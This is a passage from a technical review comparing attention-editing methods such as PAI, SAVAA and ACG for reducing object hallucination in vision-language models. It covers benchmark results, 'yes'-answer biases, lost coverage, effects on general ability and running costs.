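Redirecting the attention of gaze heads makes a model describe a different real object. This doesn't show that the model hallucinates because its attention was weak or misplaced, so it remains open whether gaze heads play a role in hallucination. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that the published gaze heads mainly read the region being described, while mostly different heads link items and pass the result on. An error in those later steps could produce a wrong word even if the gaze heads read the right patches.

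### Testing the cause separately from the remedy

A successful attention edit does not show that low attention caused the errors, because other methods can remove them too. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector on attention, word probabilities, position and repetition, and used it to choose between continuations that LLaVA-1.5 generated normally. CHAIR-S fell from 52.0% under ordinary beam search to 25.2%, and object F1 rose slightly. The model could produce more accurate captions without changes to its attention. In the PAI paper's test, adding a constant to every visual logit, which raises only the visual share of attention, increased hallucination.

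A direct test would cut captions just before the first mention of an object and pair real with hallucinated objects at the same position. The experimenter would then add a separate constant to each row's visual logits to bring the visual share to a set level. If low attention causes hallucination, lowering the share before a real object should make absent objects more likely, and raising it before a hallucinated object should make that object less likely. If attention only reflects position, neither change should have much effect.

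The same captions could be used to test whether it matters which image patches receive the attention. Moving weight from the most-attended patch to other patches, while keeping the visual share fixed, should reduce hallucinations caused by visual uncertainty but have little effect on those caused by contextual priors. Moving the same amount of weight away from random patches would be the control.

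A test on whole captions could show whether falling attention to the image explains why hallucinations become more common towards the end. The experimenter would hold the visual share of attention at its level from the start of the caption and measure how the hallucination rate changes with position. If the rate rose as steeply as before, the fall in attention could not be the main reason. These tests are worth running on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, since redirecting attention affects the two so differently.

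## Do the gains carry over to other models and benchmarks?

Most attention edits were first tested by their designers on LLaVA-1.5 and other models of its generation. It is harder for an edit to succeed when other researchers apply it to a newer model. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, comparing SAVAA, which varies its amplification from word to word, with three edits that use a fixed factor: PAI, VAF and VGA. VGA estimates which patches are relevant and directs attention to them. The table gives CHAIR-S on 500 COCO photographs.

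| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.8% | 58.8% | 41.4% |
| PAI | 39.6% | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| VAF | 36.4% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| VGA | 32.4% | 58.4% | 44.2% |
| SAVAA | 28.8% | 46.0% | 34.4% |

PAI nearly halved CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2024, but here it made two of the three models worse. VAF helped only on Qwen3-VL, and VGA made little difference on two models and made the third somewhat worse. SAVAA was the only method that clearly improved all three.

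Some of these differences are too small to mean much. VAF's increase on InternVL3.5 is four captions out of 500, and PAI's increase on LLaVA-NeXT is 29. Two independent sets of 500 captions with the same underlying error rate would differ by up to about six points in 19 of 20 comparisons. The real margin is probably narrower, because all the methods describe the same photographs. Even so, SAVAA's five-point gain on LLaVA-NeXT is no more certain than PAI's increase there. SAVAA's 12.8-point gain on Qwen3-VL is much more certain.

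Zhang and colleagues also used SHR, a benchmark in which the model describes 200 photographs from the Visual Genome collection. GPT-5-mini then compares every sentence with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and positions.

| Hallucinated sentences (SHR) | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.4% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| PAI | 32.8% | 26.2% | 24.3% |
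| VAF | 31.9% | 24.0% | 25.9% |
| VGA | 31.1% | 22.7% | 25.4% |
| SAVAA | 30.7% | 22.1% | 22.4% |

On two of the models, PAI had the opposite effect from the one it had in the CHAIR test. On Qwen3-VL, it reduced CHAIR-S but increased the share of hallucinated sentences, and on InternVL3.5, it increased CHAIR-S but reduced that share. On AMBER, it increased the hallucination rate for all three models. CHAIR only counts 80 kinds of object, so PAI may be replacing one kind of error with another, or much of the variation may be noise. Either way, PAI's result on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its result on another, even for the same model.

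SAVAA still comes first on SHR, but by a smaller margin. On LLaVA-NeXT, it reduced the share of hallucinated objects in CHAIR by 9% and the share of hallucinated sentences in SHR by only 2%. On Qwen3-VL, the reductions were 21% and 4%. The gain carried over in full only on InternVL3.5, where both shares fell by 14%.

### Default settings against tuned ones

Zhang and colleagues tuned SAVAA separately for each model, using 500 validation samples from CHAIR, but ran the other methods with default settings. They set SAVAA's text-suppression factor to 1.7 for LLaVA-NeXT, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL and 1.6 for InternVL3.5. In their sensitivity tests, a factor of 1.1 gave CHAIR-S scores of 35.4%, 53.8% and 41.2% respectively, about the same as VAF's, so one poorly chosen setting is enough to remove SAVAA's advantage.

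In SAVAA's favour, the tuning images were separate from the test images, and the chosen values did not always give the best test results. For example, a text factor of 1.8 would have reduced InternVL3.5's CHAIR-S to 29.8%. The settings also stayed the same on the other benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues set PAI's $\alpha$ to 0.2 on all three models, whereas the original PAI paper used 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and reserved 0.2 for models that condense the image into a few tokens. On LLaVA-NeXT, they also edited every layer, which had erased PAI's whole gain on Shikra. The retest therefore shows that PAI can't simply be moved to a new model with these settings, but it is weak evidence about how a tuned version would perform.

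Settings probably transfer badly between models, partly because the number of visual tokens differs. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, resized images to 336 by 336 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL, which produced 144 visual tokens per image, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. The offset shared by all logits in a row may also differ between models, so VAF could have lowered attention to the image on some of the newer ones.

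Another method shows how far the best strength can vary. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, introduce ACG, which compares each head's normal output $o$ with its output when the image is masked. Masking leaves only the text average, so moving the output away from the masked version by a factor $\gamma$ gives

$$o'=o+\gamma\,(o-\bar v_{\text{text}})=(1+\gamma)M\,\bar v_{\text{image}}+\bigl(1-(1+\gamma)M\bigr)\bar v_{\text{text}}$$

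This has the same effect as multiplying the visual share $M$ by $1+\gamma$. ACG then removes the part of the correction that points along the text average. Jo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.4 for Qwen-VL and 0.3 for MiniGPT-4. The highest setting would raise a visual share of 10% to 34%, and the lowest would raise it to 13%.

With $\gamma=2.0$, ACG reduced CHAIR-S from 31.2% to 25.2% on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the model on which PAI and VAF did harm in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and from 33.8% to 31.0% on LLaVA-NeXT-13B. So LLaVA-NeXT can benefit from being steered towards the image, at least by ACG's method.

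The PAI paper found that adding a constant to all visual logits increased hallucination, but this may not hold for other constants. Without its final step, ACG makes the same kind of change by a different amount in each head, yet it lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 56.2% to 30.4%.

### PAI on LLaVA-1.5: four tests, two answers

Researchers also report conflicting results for PAI on LLaVA-1.5, the model it was designed for, so a change of model cannot be the only problem. The figures below are all CHAIR-S scores for that model. The last row comes from *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces FLASH, a method that adjusts fine and coarse spatial patterns in the attention scores and value vectors.

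| Tested by | Unedited | PAI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PAI's developers) | 46.6% | 24.8% | −21.8 |
| Jo and colleagues | 56.2% | 25.6% | −30.6 |
| Lei and colleagues | 56.6% | 54.0% | −2.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | 48.1% | 47.8% | −0.3 |

The drop in the AdaIAT paper, from 49.0% to 31.8%, is closer to the first two rows. Caption length doesn't explain the split, since Jo and Lei both allowed 128 tokens. Random sampling might explain part of Lei's result. Lei's unedited model scored 85.5% on POPE's random COCO questions, compared with about 89% in the two retests that used greedy decoding, which suggests that Lei used sampling. But PAI still gained almost 15 points under nucleus sampling in the original tests, and Lu and colleagues found no benefit even with greedy decoding.

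The two greedy retests agree almost exactly on POPE, where PAI scored 89.3% on the random questions in both. They differ only on captions. The most likely explanation is that the caption tests used different settings or code, especially since users have to enter the layers by hand in PAI's released code.

Results on other models are also mixed. Lu and colleagues found that PAI raised CHAIR-S from 49.2% to 50.4% on Shikra but lowered it from 42.8% to 37.6% on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. On InstructBLIP, Lei and colleagues found that PAI lowered CHAIR-S from 29.0% to 24.6% when captions were limited to 64 tokens but raised it from 54.2% to 56.8% with a limit of 128.

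The ranking of the methods also varies across tests. PAI beat VCD, the contrastive method that adds noise to the image, by 29 points in Jo and colleagues' 128-token test. In Lei and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, PAI won by less than six points at 128 tokens and lost by two at 64. Lu and colleagues found that PAI beat VCD on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 but lost to it on Shikra.

The most consistent pattern is that methods tend to do best in their own developers' tests. CAI, ACG and FLASH each had the lowest CHAIR-S in their developers' caption test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, or in the longer test if there were two. To their credit, the researchers also reported exceptions. PAI beat ACG at 64 tokens and FLASH by five points on the 13-billion-parameter model.

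### Attention sinks on Qwen and Gemma

Zhu and colleagues tested two methods that edit the start token against their own BOS Summary on more recent models. Such edits are related to visual reweighting but act on a different part of the attention row. ZeroTuning rescales the attention that each head gives the start token, and SinkTrack inserts information about the input into that token. Both ran on top of step-by-step reasoning prompts. The table gives average accuracy on POPE and three tests of general understanding and reasoning.

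| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 72.6% | 77.3% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| With ZeroTuning | 74.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| With SinkTrack | 73.9% | 74.6% | 65.8% | 71.2% |

Both methods helped on Qwen2.5-VL and hurt on the other three models, including the next generation of the same family. A lack of tuning may explain SinkTrack's losses, since it ran with its published configuration. This explanation is less convincing for ZeroTuning, because Zhu and colleagues tried five coefficients, including 1.0, which should leave the attention unchanged. ZeroTuning's loss of 2.4 points on Qwen3-VL therefore means that they chose the coefficient on other data or that something else in the setup differed.

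On POPE alone, neither method changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points on any of the four models.

### Why yes-or-no scores barely move

SAVAA had even less effect on POPE. Averaged over three image collections, its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the unedited model's for every model and every version of the benchmark.

SAVAA has little to adjust in one-word answers, because there is no long caption to draw attention away from the image. The easier questions also leave little room for improvement, since the unedited models already answered 91–93% of the random ones correctly.

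Even PAI's small gains on POPE may not come from its attention edit. Lei and colleagues found that the edit alone took LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on the A-OKVQA questions from 74.8% to 74.6%. Adding PAI's contrastive decoding raised it to 75.8%. Lu and colleagues also attribute PAI's improvement on POPE mainly to contrastive decoding. Both teams were promoting methods that work without contrastive decoding, but their results agree.

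Changing a model's attention can still raise its accuracy substantially on yes-or-no questions. Ding and colleagues trained a small network to correct a model's attention when a detector flags a likely hallucination, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on COCO questions by 5.9 points. The network learned from labelled examples, so this isn't a training-free edit. The correction also raised the share of "yes" answers from 40.9% to 50.5%, which can improve a POPE score even if the model is no better at recognizing objects.

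### When more "yes" answers look like better grounding

Because half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, the accuracy $A$ and the share $Y$ of "yes" answers determine two further rates:

$$\text{"yes" to present objects}=A+Y-\tfrac12,\qquad \text{"yes" to absent objects}=Y-A+\tfrac12$$

The second is the rate of hallucination. Accuracy can rise while this rate gets worse, if the model also recognises enough additional real objects.

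*The Mirage of Performance Gains* argues that this happens with contrastive decoding. It reports accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding. The last two columns are calculated from those two figures.

| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" share | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random: unedited | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
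| COCO, random: VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial: unedited | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial: VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, VCD improved accuracy by 1.5 points, although the model accepted absent objects almost four times as often. The unedited model had said "yes" too rarely, so a general shift towards "yes" corrected more answers than it made wrong. On the GQA questions, the unedited model already said "yes" slightly too often, and the same shift lowered accuracy.

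The push towards "yes" comes from the degraded image. Given noisy versions of the COCO pictures, the model said "yes" only 28.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores from that run, which penalises "no". As controls, *Mirage* either added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt or changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither change helps the model use the image better, but both produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

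They also found a second source of misleading gains in tests that sample words at random. Contrastive methods usually discard any word whose probability is far below that of the top word. In one example, the model gave the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would get this question wrong 8.8% of the time, but once "yes" is discarded, the model always answers "no". The improvement comes from making the choice less random, which greedy decoding would do without a contrastive method.

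*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the contrastive correction pushes harder against false "yes" answers than true ones, as a useful correction should. For VCD on LLaVA-1.5, the false "yes" received the stronger push in 52.3% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. SID, another contrastive method, did better at 69.1%, but on average it still made both kinds of "yes" more likely. In captions, the paper found that greedy decoding accounted for most of the reported gains, and that random noise of a similar size worked at least as well as the contrastive correction.

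The argument about greedy decoding does not undermine the large caption gains of attention edits, because most of those tests used greedy decoding from the start. The argument about "yes" answers is more of a threat. Zhang and colleagues' results for LLaVA-NeXT on the adversarial questions show the pattern clearly:

| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
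|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.2% | 93.8% | 33.5% |
| PAI | 77.2% | 95.1% | 40.7% |
| VAF | 77.8% | 95.9% | 40.3% |
| SAVAA | 80.2% | 93.8% | 33.5% |

PAI and VAF helped the model recognise one or two more real objects in a hundred, but also led it to report about seven more false ones. LLaVA-NeXT already answered "yes" to 64% of these questions, so pushing it further towards "yes" lowered its accuracy. The same push could raise accuracy on LLaVA-1.5, which leans towards "no" on many POPE subsets. That may be why VAF gained around two points on POPE in its original tests and lost accuracy here. The three researchers who developed VAF also wrote *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, which criticises the benchmark that provides much of their evidence for VAF.

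An edit can shift a model's answers towards "yes" and still be useful. LLaVA-1.5 already leaned towards "yes" on questions about OpenImages photographs, and Ding and colleagues' trained correction still raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 81.1%. The rate of false "yes" answers stayed at about a third, so the model had become better at telling present objects from absent ones.

A fair comparison would add a constant to the unedited model's score for "yes" until it answered "yes" as often as the edited model. Any remaining difference in accuracy would be harder to explain as a change in general preference for "yes".

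### Narrow test beds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The results are inconsistent across these models, and even consistent results would be weak evidence about much larger ones.

The test images also cover a narrow range. CHAIR depends on COCO's labels, and A-OKVQA, another of POPE's collections, reuses COCO photographs. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of images affects the size of the gain. Their correction reduced Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR-S from 37.5% to 21.0% on Flickr30k photographs, but only from 21.0% to 18.0% on COCO. Neither collection resembles medical scans, charts or screenshots.

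Most comparisons give a single score per method, with no estimate of how much it would vary. Zhu and colleagues, an exception, report standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.7 points on POPE, which is as large as many of the POPE gains that other papers report.

Independent tests are even rarer. Bendre and colleagues had no method of their own to promote, but they studied contrastive decoding rather than attention edits. The retests of PAI and VAF all come from teams with a competing method, who had much more reason to tune their own method carefully than to find the best settings for a rival's.

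Outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models. Applying an attention edit requires access to the logits inside each layer, and a company that offers its model only through an app or API does not provide them. The company could apply such an edit itself, but users and independent researchers could not check whether it helped.

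## What the edits cost in coverage and general ability

A strong enough edit can produce an excellent CHAIR score just by making the model name fewer objects. Liu and colleagues showed where this begins by varying PAI's amplification factor α and reporting object F1 alongside CHAIR-S. Every edited run also subtracted text-only scores, with γ at its published value of 1.1. A dash marks settings where Liu and colleagues stopped the test because the responses had degraded too far.

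| α | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIR-S | F1 | MiniGPT-4: CHAIR-S | F1 | Shikra: CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.2% | 75.9% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 76.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 75.2% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9% | 15.1% | 67.4% | 55.2% | 75.3% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7% | 5.4% | 61.5% | 51.6% | 75.8% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6% | – | – | 37.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.7 | – | – | – | – | 14.4% | 64.9% |

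On LLaVA-1.5, an α of 0.4 does little, 0.5 nearly halves CHAIR-S, and 0.6 gives the best hallucination score together with the worst captions. Only one of the tested values is clearly useful. (The PAI paper gives the F1 at 0.5 as 75.7% in another table, so a difference of one point means little.)

Recall, estimated from CHAIR-I and F1, is about 68% for LLaVA-1.5 without the edit, 62% at α = 0.5 and 47% at α = 0.6. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore loses about a quarter of the real objects that the model named at 0.5. The same change improves CHAIR-I only from 6.8% to 4.8% but cuts CHAIR-S by more than two thirds, so much of the apparent gain probably comes from captions that mention fewer objects.

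No single amplification value suits all three models. MiniGPT-4 does best at 0.2, where its estimated recall stays at 57%, but its recall falls to 45% at the setting that works best for LLaVA. Shikra hardly responds below 0.5. It improves at 0.6 with no loss of recall, but at 0.7 its recall drops from 67% to 50%. Liu and colleagues point to the number of visual tokens and differences in the original attention weights as reasons. The token count can't be the whole explanation, because Shikra, like LLaVA, has many visual tokens but tolerates more amplification.

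The change may be so abrupt because the softmax is exponential. Raising α by 0.1 adds 1 to a visual logit of 10, which multiplies that patch's attention relative to the text by 2.7. A patch with a logit of 2 gains only 22%. A few patches with high logits could therefore take most of the attention in a row after one or two such increases, and PAI repeats the edit in nearly every layer. The PAI paper doesn't report the logits, so this is a guess.

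A newer model can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues varied SAVAA's maximum amplification on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Maximum factor | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48.8% | 8.3% | 75.4% |
| 1.3 (published) | 46.0% | 8.4% | 75.2% |
| 1.4 | 39.6% | 8.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.5 | 33.6% | 7.4% | 71.9% |
| 1.6 | 25.2% | 4.6% | 68.7% |
| 2.0 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 55.9% |

Estimated recall falls from 64% at the weakest setting to 39% at the strongest. A factor of 1.4 looks better than the published factor, and 1.5 already lowers F1 by three points. On LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, F1 moved by only about a point over the same range, so a safe setting on one model is a poor guide to what is safe on another.

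### Real objects lost at the published settings

Liu and colleagues left F1 out of their main results because it differed little between methods. But F1 can stay stable even when a method gains precision by losing recall. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose own method is SPARC, measured precision and recall separately for LLaVA-1.5, averaging over five random samples of 500 COCO photographs.

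| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| PAI | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| SPARC | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

PAI cut the share of invented objects by about two fifths but lowered recall by seven points. PAI's own sweep gives a similar estimated loss of about six points at α = 0.5, although the two papers' recall figures start from different levels.

Jung and colleagues think the model's attention stops moving around the image. They had LLaVA-1.5 write 3,000 detailed captions and recorded how its attention was spread over the image at each of the first 100 tokens. They compared every pair of these patterns using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much attention has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. With PAI's absolute-value rule, the distances shrank and the pattern stayed almost the same throughout the caption. The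 rule also increased the attention on visual sinks relative to other patches. This fits the arithmetic, since among patches with positive logits, the rule adds the most to the highest logits.

The direction of causation is less certain. A caption that keeps describing the same object would also produce a static pattern, and PAI's captions sometimes repeat details. In one example from the paper's appendix, the edited description of a park bench mentions the trees and bushes in the background twice.

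SPARC tries to amplify patches when they become relevant. At each token it compares a patch's attention $a_{i,j}$ in one layer with a running average $\tilde a_{i-1,j}$ of its earlier attention:

$$r_{i,j}=\frac{a_{i,j}-\tilde a_{i-1,j}}{\tilde a_{i-1,j}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, SPARC selects a patch if $r_{i,j}$ exceeds 1.5, meaning its attention is more than 2.5 times its running average. The latest value makes up 90% of that average, so the comparison is mostly with the preceding token, and a visual sink that draws heavy attention at every step is not selected. Each time SPARC selects a patch, it multiplies the patch's stored value vectors by 1.1 in all layers, so after ten selections they are 2.6 times their original size. Because nothing renormalises the row, the head's output can grow as well.

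In a human comparison of 100 captions, raters preferred SPARC to plain amplification for recall and slightly preferred plain amplification for precision. PAI did better on CLAIR, in which GPT-4o judges whether a caption and a detailed reference caption describe the same image, than it did on recall. PAI raised CLAIR scores by 0.5 and 0.8 points on two collections, and SPARC raised them by 5.1 and 3.4. On Qwen2-VL, a stronger model, SPARC added only 1.4 points on each collection.

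*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents SADI, which takes the median of the absolute logits across heads for each patch and adds part of it to the heads that deviate from it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SADI lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 20.4% and CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 4.9%. Xu and colleagues cite its F1 of 76.4% as evidence that descriptions stay rich. The Devils paper reports the same starting CHAIR scores for the unedited model, with an F1 of 76.7%. If that F1 also applies to the SADI baseline, estimated recall fell from about 70% to 64% while F1 barely changed.

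A smaller reduction in hallucination can come with almost no loss of recall. *Attention Hijackers* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) identifies words in the request that pull later attention towards the same uninformative regions, and blocks the flow of visual information into those words. On LLaVA-1.5 this lowered CHAIR-S from 48.0% to 41.8%, while recall stayed at 77%. On MiniGPT-4, CHAIR-S fell by 5.2 points and recall by 1.7.

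### Coverage and hallucination on AMBER

Zhang and colleagues' AMBER results put coverage next to hallucination on three newer models.

| Coverage / hallucination rate | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.9% / 49.2% | 73.6% / 59.2% | 74.2% / 62.2% |
| PAI | 64.7% / 50.9% | 74.1% / 63.4% | 74.9% / 66.0% |
| VAF | 63.2% / 47.4% | 72.8% / 56.6% | 71.6% / 53.2% |
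| VGA | 62.4% / 40.7% | 73.3% / 60.3% | 74.0% / 62.1% |
| SAVAA | 61.2% / 39.9% | 72.1% / 51.3% | 72.3% / 50.2% |

No method both raised coverage and lowered the hallucination rate on any model. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the two rose or fell together. In the other, VGA slightly lowered coverage and slightly raised the hallucination rate on Qwen3-VL.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, PAI raised both recall and hallucination on all three models, whereas in Jung and colleagues' test it lowered both. The strength of the edit may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used a weak setting, an α of 0.2. In PAI's own sweep on LLaVA-1.5, that setting raised CHAIR-S and estimated recall by about a point each. Weak amplification may lead these models to mention slightly more objects, both real and hallucinated, and strong amplification may lead them to mention fewer, though the increase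 on LLaVA-1.5 is small enough to be noise.

SAVAA's trade-off looks favourable. On InternVL3.5 it lowered the hallucination rate by 12 points and coverage by 1.9 points, a better result than VAF's on both measures. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by 13%, from 7.5% to 6.5%, while coverage fell by less than 3% of its original value. However, invented objects tend to come late in a description, so leaving out a few late details can remove more errors than the loss of coverage suggests. A useful control would be to trim the unedited model's descriptions until they covered 72.3% of the objects, then compare the hallucination rates.

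Zhang and colleagues answer the charge of excessive caution mainly with a token count on Qwen3-VL. Across 500 COCO captions, the model generated 168,503 tokens with SAVAA and 167,284 without it. GPT-5-mini marked 8,180 tokens as hallucinated with SAVAA, down from 9,439, or about 16 per caption instead of 19. However, the count would also fall if captions stayed the same length but replaced specific claims with remarks about the mood, because GPT-5-mini was told not to mark words that the image leaves uncertain. F1 stayed at 75%, which is evidence against a large shift of this kind.

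Suppressing more text shows the same trade on two of the models. Extending SAVAA's text suppression from the input to the caption as well had the following effect:

| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text only: CHAIR-S | 28.8% | 46.0% | 34.4% |
| All text: CHAIR-S | 26.4% | 41.8% | 38.4% |
| Input text only: F1 | 71.2% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| All text: F1 | 69.6% | 74.2% | 75.1% |

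F1 falls by 1.6 points on LLaVA-NeXT and 1.0 on Qwen3-VL, and barely changes on InternVL3.5. Suppressing all text also made hallucination worse on InternVL3.5, so the narrower edit is better there, without a trade-off.

### Tests of general ability

An edit that improves captions could still make the model worse at other tasks. Giving the image more attention leaves less for the other inputs, and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises work on image amplification for not measuring that loss.

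There is little evidence on how the best-known edits affect general ability. Liu and colleagues evaluated PAI only with hallucination benchmarks and GPT-4V grading. Zhang and colleagues cite POPE as evidence that SAVAA preserves the model's usefulness, but SAVAA's amplification starts only at the second token, so POPE's one-token answers can't reveal any harm from it. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, SAVAA's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all equal the unedited model's to two decimal places on both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. PAI does act on the first token, and on LLaVA-NeXT it lowered accuracy on these questions from 85.3% to 83.9%.

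*ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest set of general tests. It runs the model twice at each step. One run raises attention in heads that strongly favour text, to give the image more influence, and the other lowers attention to the most-attended patches. ASCD then subtracts a portion of the second run's scores from the first's. The printed algorithm raises every logit in the chosen heads, including those for text, so the code presumably restricts the edit to visual tokens. The table also includes VCD and another contrastive method, ICD, which adds a misleading instruction to the prompt.

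| Test | What it covers | Unedited | VCD | ICD | ASCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills | 31.2 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| GQA | Objects and relations in photographs | 61.3 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in images | 57.8 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| MMMU | College-level problems | 34.2 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 34.8 |

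ASCD gained about two points on MM-Vet and ScienceQA and stayed within a point of the unedited model on the other benchmarks. This is good evidence that steering attention need not damage general ability, but weaker evidence that it caused the gains, because ASCD also uses contrastive decoding. ICD, which never edits attention directly, matched ASCD on MM-Vet and beat it on MMMU, despite the paper's statement that both contrastive methods consistently do worse than the unedited model.

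ASCD lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 53.2% to 35.6% under greedy decoding, but Wang and colleagues give no recall or F1 for the captions, so part of the drop may come from lost coverage. *Conscious Gaze* (2025), which redirects attention only when it detects a conflict between image and text, reports gains on POPE and robust general performance.

PAI leaves some abilities unchanged, such as the comparisons and relations in MMHal-Bench, which Liu and colleagues class as logical questions. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a different remedy, having the model re-examine enlarged crops of the image, and scores rose by 12.2 points on attributes but only 5.4 on relations. The paper argues that many relation errors arise when the model misinterprets what it sees, so a closer look adds no evidence. The same limit could apply to attention edits, although AdaptVis improved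 spatial answers by changing where attention fell.

### Reasoning, text-only tasks and safety

Multi-step reasoning is a harder test because the model has to use its own earlier conclusions as well as the image. Zhu and colleagues tested the two start-token edits, ZeroTuning and SinkTrack, on M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.2% with ZeroTuning and to 59.5% with SinkTrack. On POPE, both edits scored slightly higher than the same step-by-step prompt without them, so POPE alone would not have revealed the loss. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither edit changed M3CoT accuracy by as much as one point.

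Those edits don't change the visual logits, so the losses don't show that PAI or SAVAA would harm reasoning. More attention to the image can even help. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) examined whether models look at an image again when their reasoning describes re-examining it. Doubling attention to the image tokens at that point raised accuracy by 18.2% for a model trained to reason at length. The paper presents this as a proof of concept. Attention was boosted at only one chosen moment, so the result gives little evidence about amplifying it throughout a long chain of reasoning.

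*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) comes closer to a sustained edit. It strengthens selected heads in multimodal reasoning models. Of more than 24 scaling strategies tested, a moderate factor of 1.14 gave the best trade-off. VHR uses a much larger factor of 2, which was tuned for captions.

When a request has no image, PAI's attention rule and SPARC have nothing to edit, because they change only visual tokens. SAVAA's text suppression would still apply, and so would a temperature on the whole attention row. With the LLaVA-NeXT settings, SAVAA would divide the logits of the user's request by 1.7. A developer can avoid this by switching the edit off when there is no image, but that doesn't help with a long conversation that began with a photograph and moved on to other things.

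Sink edits, at least, can improve a model's performance on one task and worsen it on another. In Zhu and colleagues' text-only tests, ZeroTuning raised Gemma-3-12B's score on mathematics problems from 70.1% to 76.4% but lowered its score on conversational question answering from 57.6% to 54.7%.

Safety behaviour is the largest gap in the evaluations. The papers on PAI, SAVAA and ASCD report no test of whether an edited model still refuses harmful requests or resists instructions hidden in an image. VisFlow and VAF reduce attention to the system prompt, which could weaken the rules of conduct developers often put there. Raising attention to the image could also give more influence to a malicious instruction written on a sign or in a screenshot. Neither harm is certain, and the system prompt's share of attention may mostly reflect the start-token sink. A basic test would run the same harmful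 requests with the edit on and off, including some placed inside the image.

These gaps matter more for a general assistant than for a program that only writes captions. Evaluations cover reading text nearly as poorly as they cover safety. ASCD's gain of 0.1 points on TextVQA is reassuring for that method, but it doesn't show how well a model reads long documents, charts or small print under a strong uniform edit.

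### Running costs

Changing a few hundred numbers in an attention row takes very little time. Inference slows more when an edit requires extra passes through the model or prevents it from using the fastest attention code.

PAI's subtraction step requires a second, text-only pass for every token. Liu and colleagues report almost the same speed as the unedited model, but Zhang and colleagues found PAI substantially slower than SAVAA when they timed both on LLaVA-NeXT-7B with one A100 graphics processor. Batching could explain the difference, since a processor with spare capacity can run both passes at once with little extra delay, while a busy server has less spare capacity. ASCD also needs two passes, both with the image, which seems inconsistent with its abstract's description of the overhead as negligible. It also needs about 500 reference images to choose the heads.

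SAVAA and SADI use one pass. At each new word, SAVAA only looks up a grounding score and computes the entropy, and SADI computes a median and a standard deviation over heads at each edited layer.

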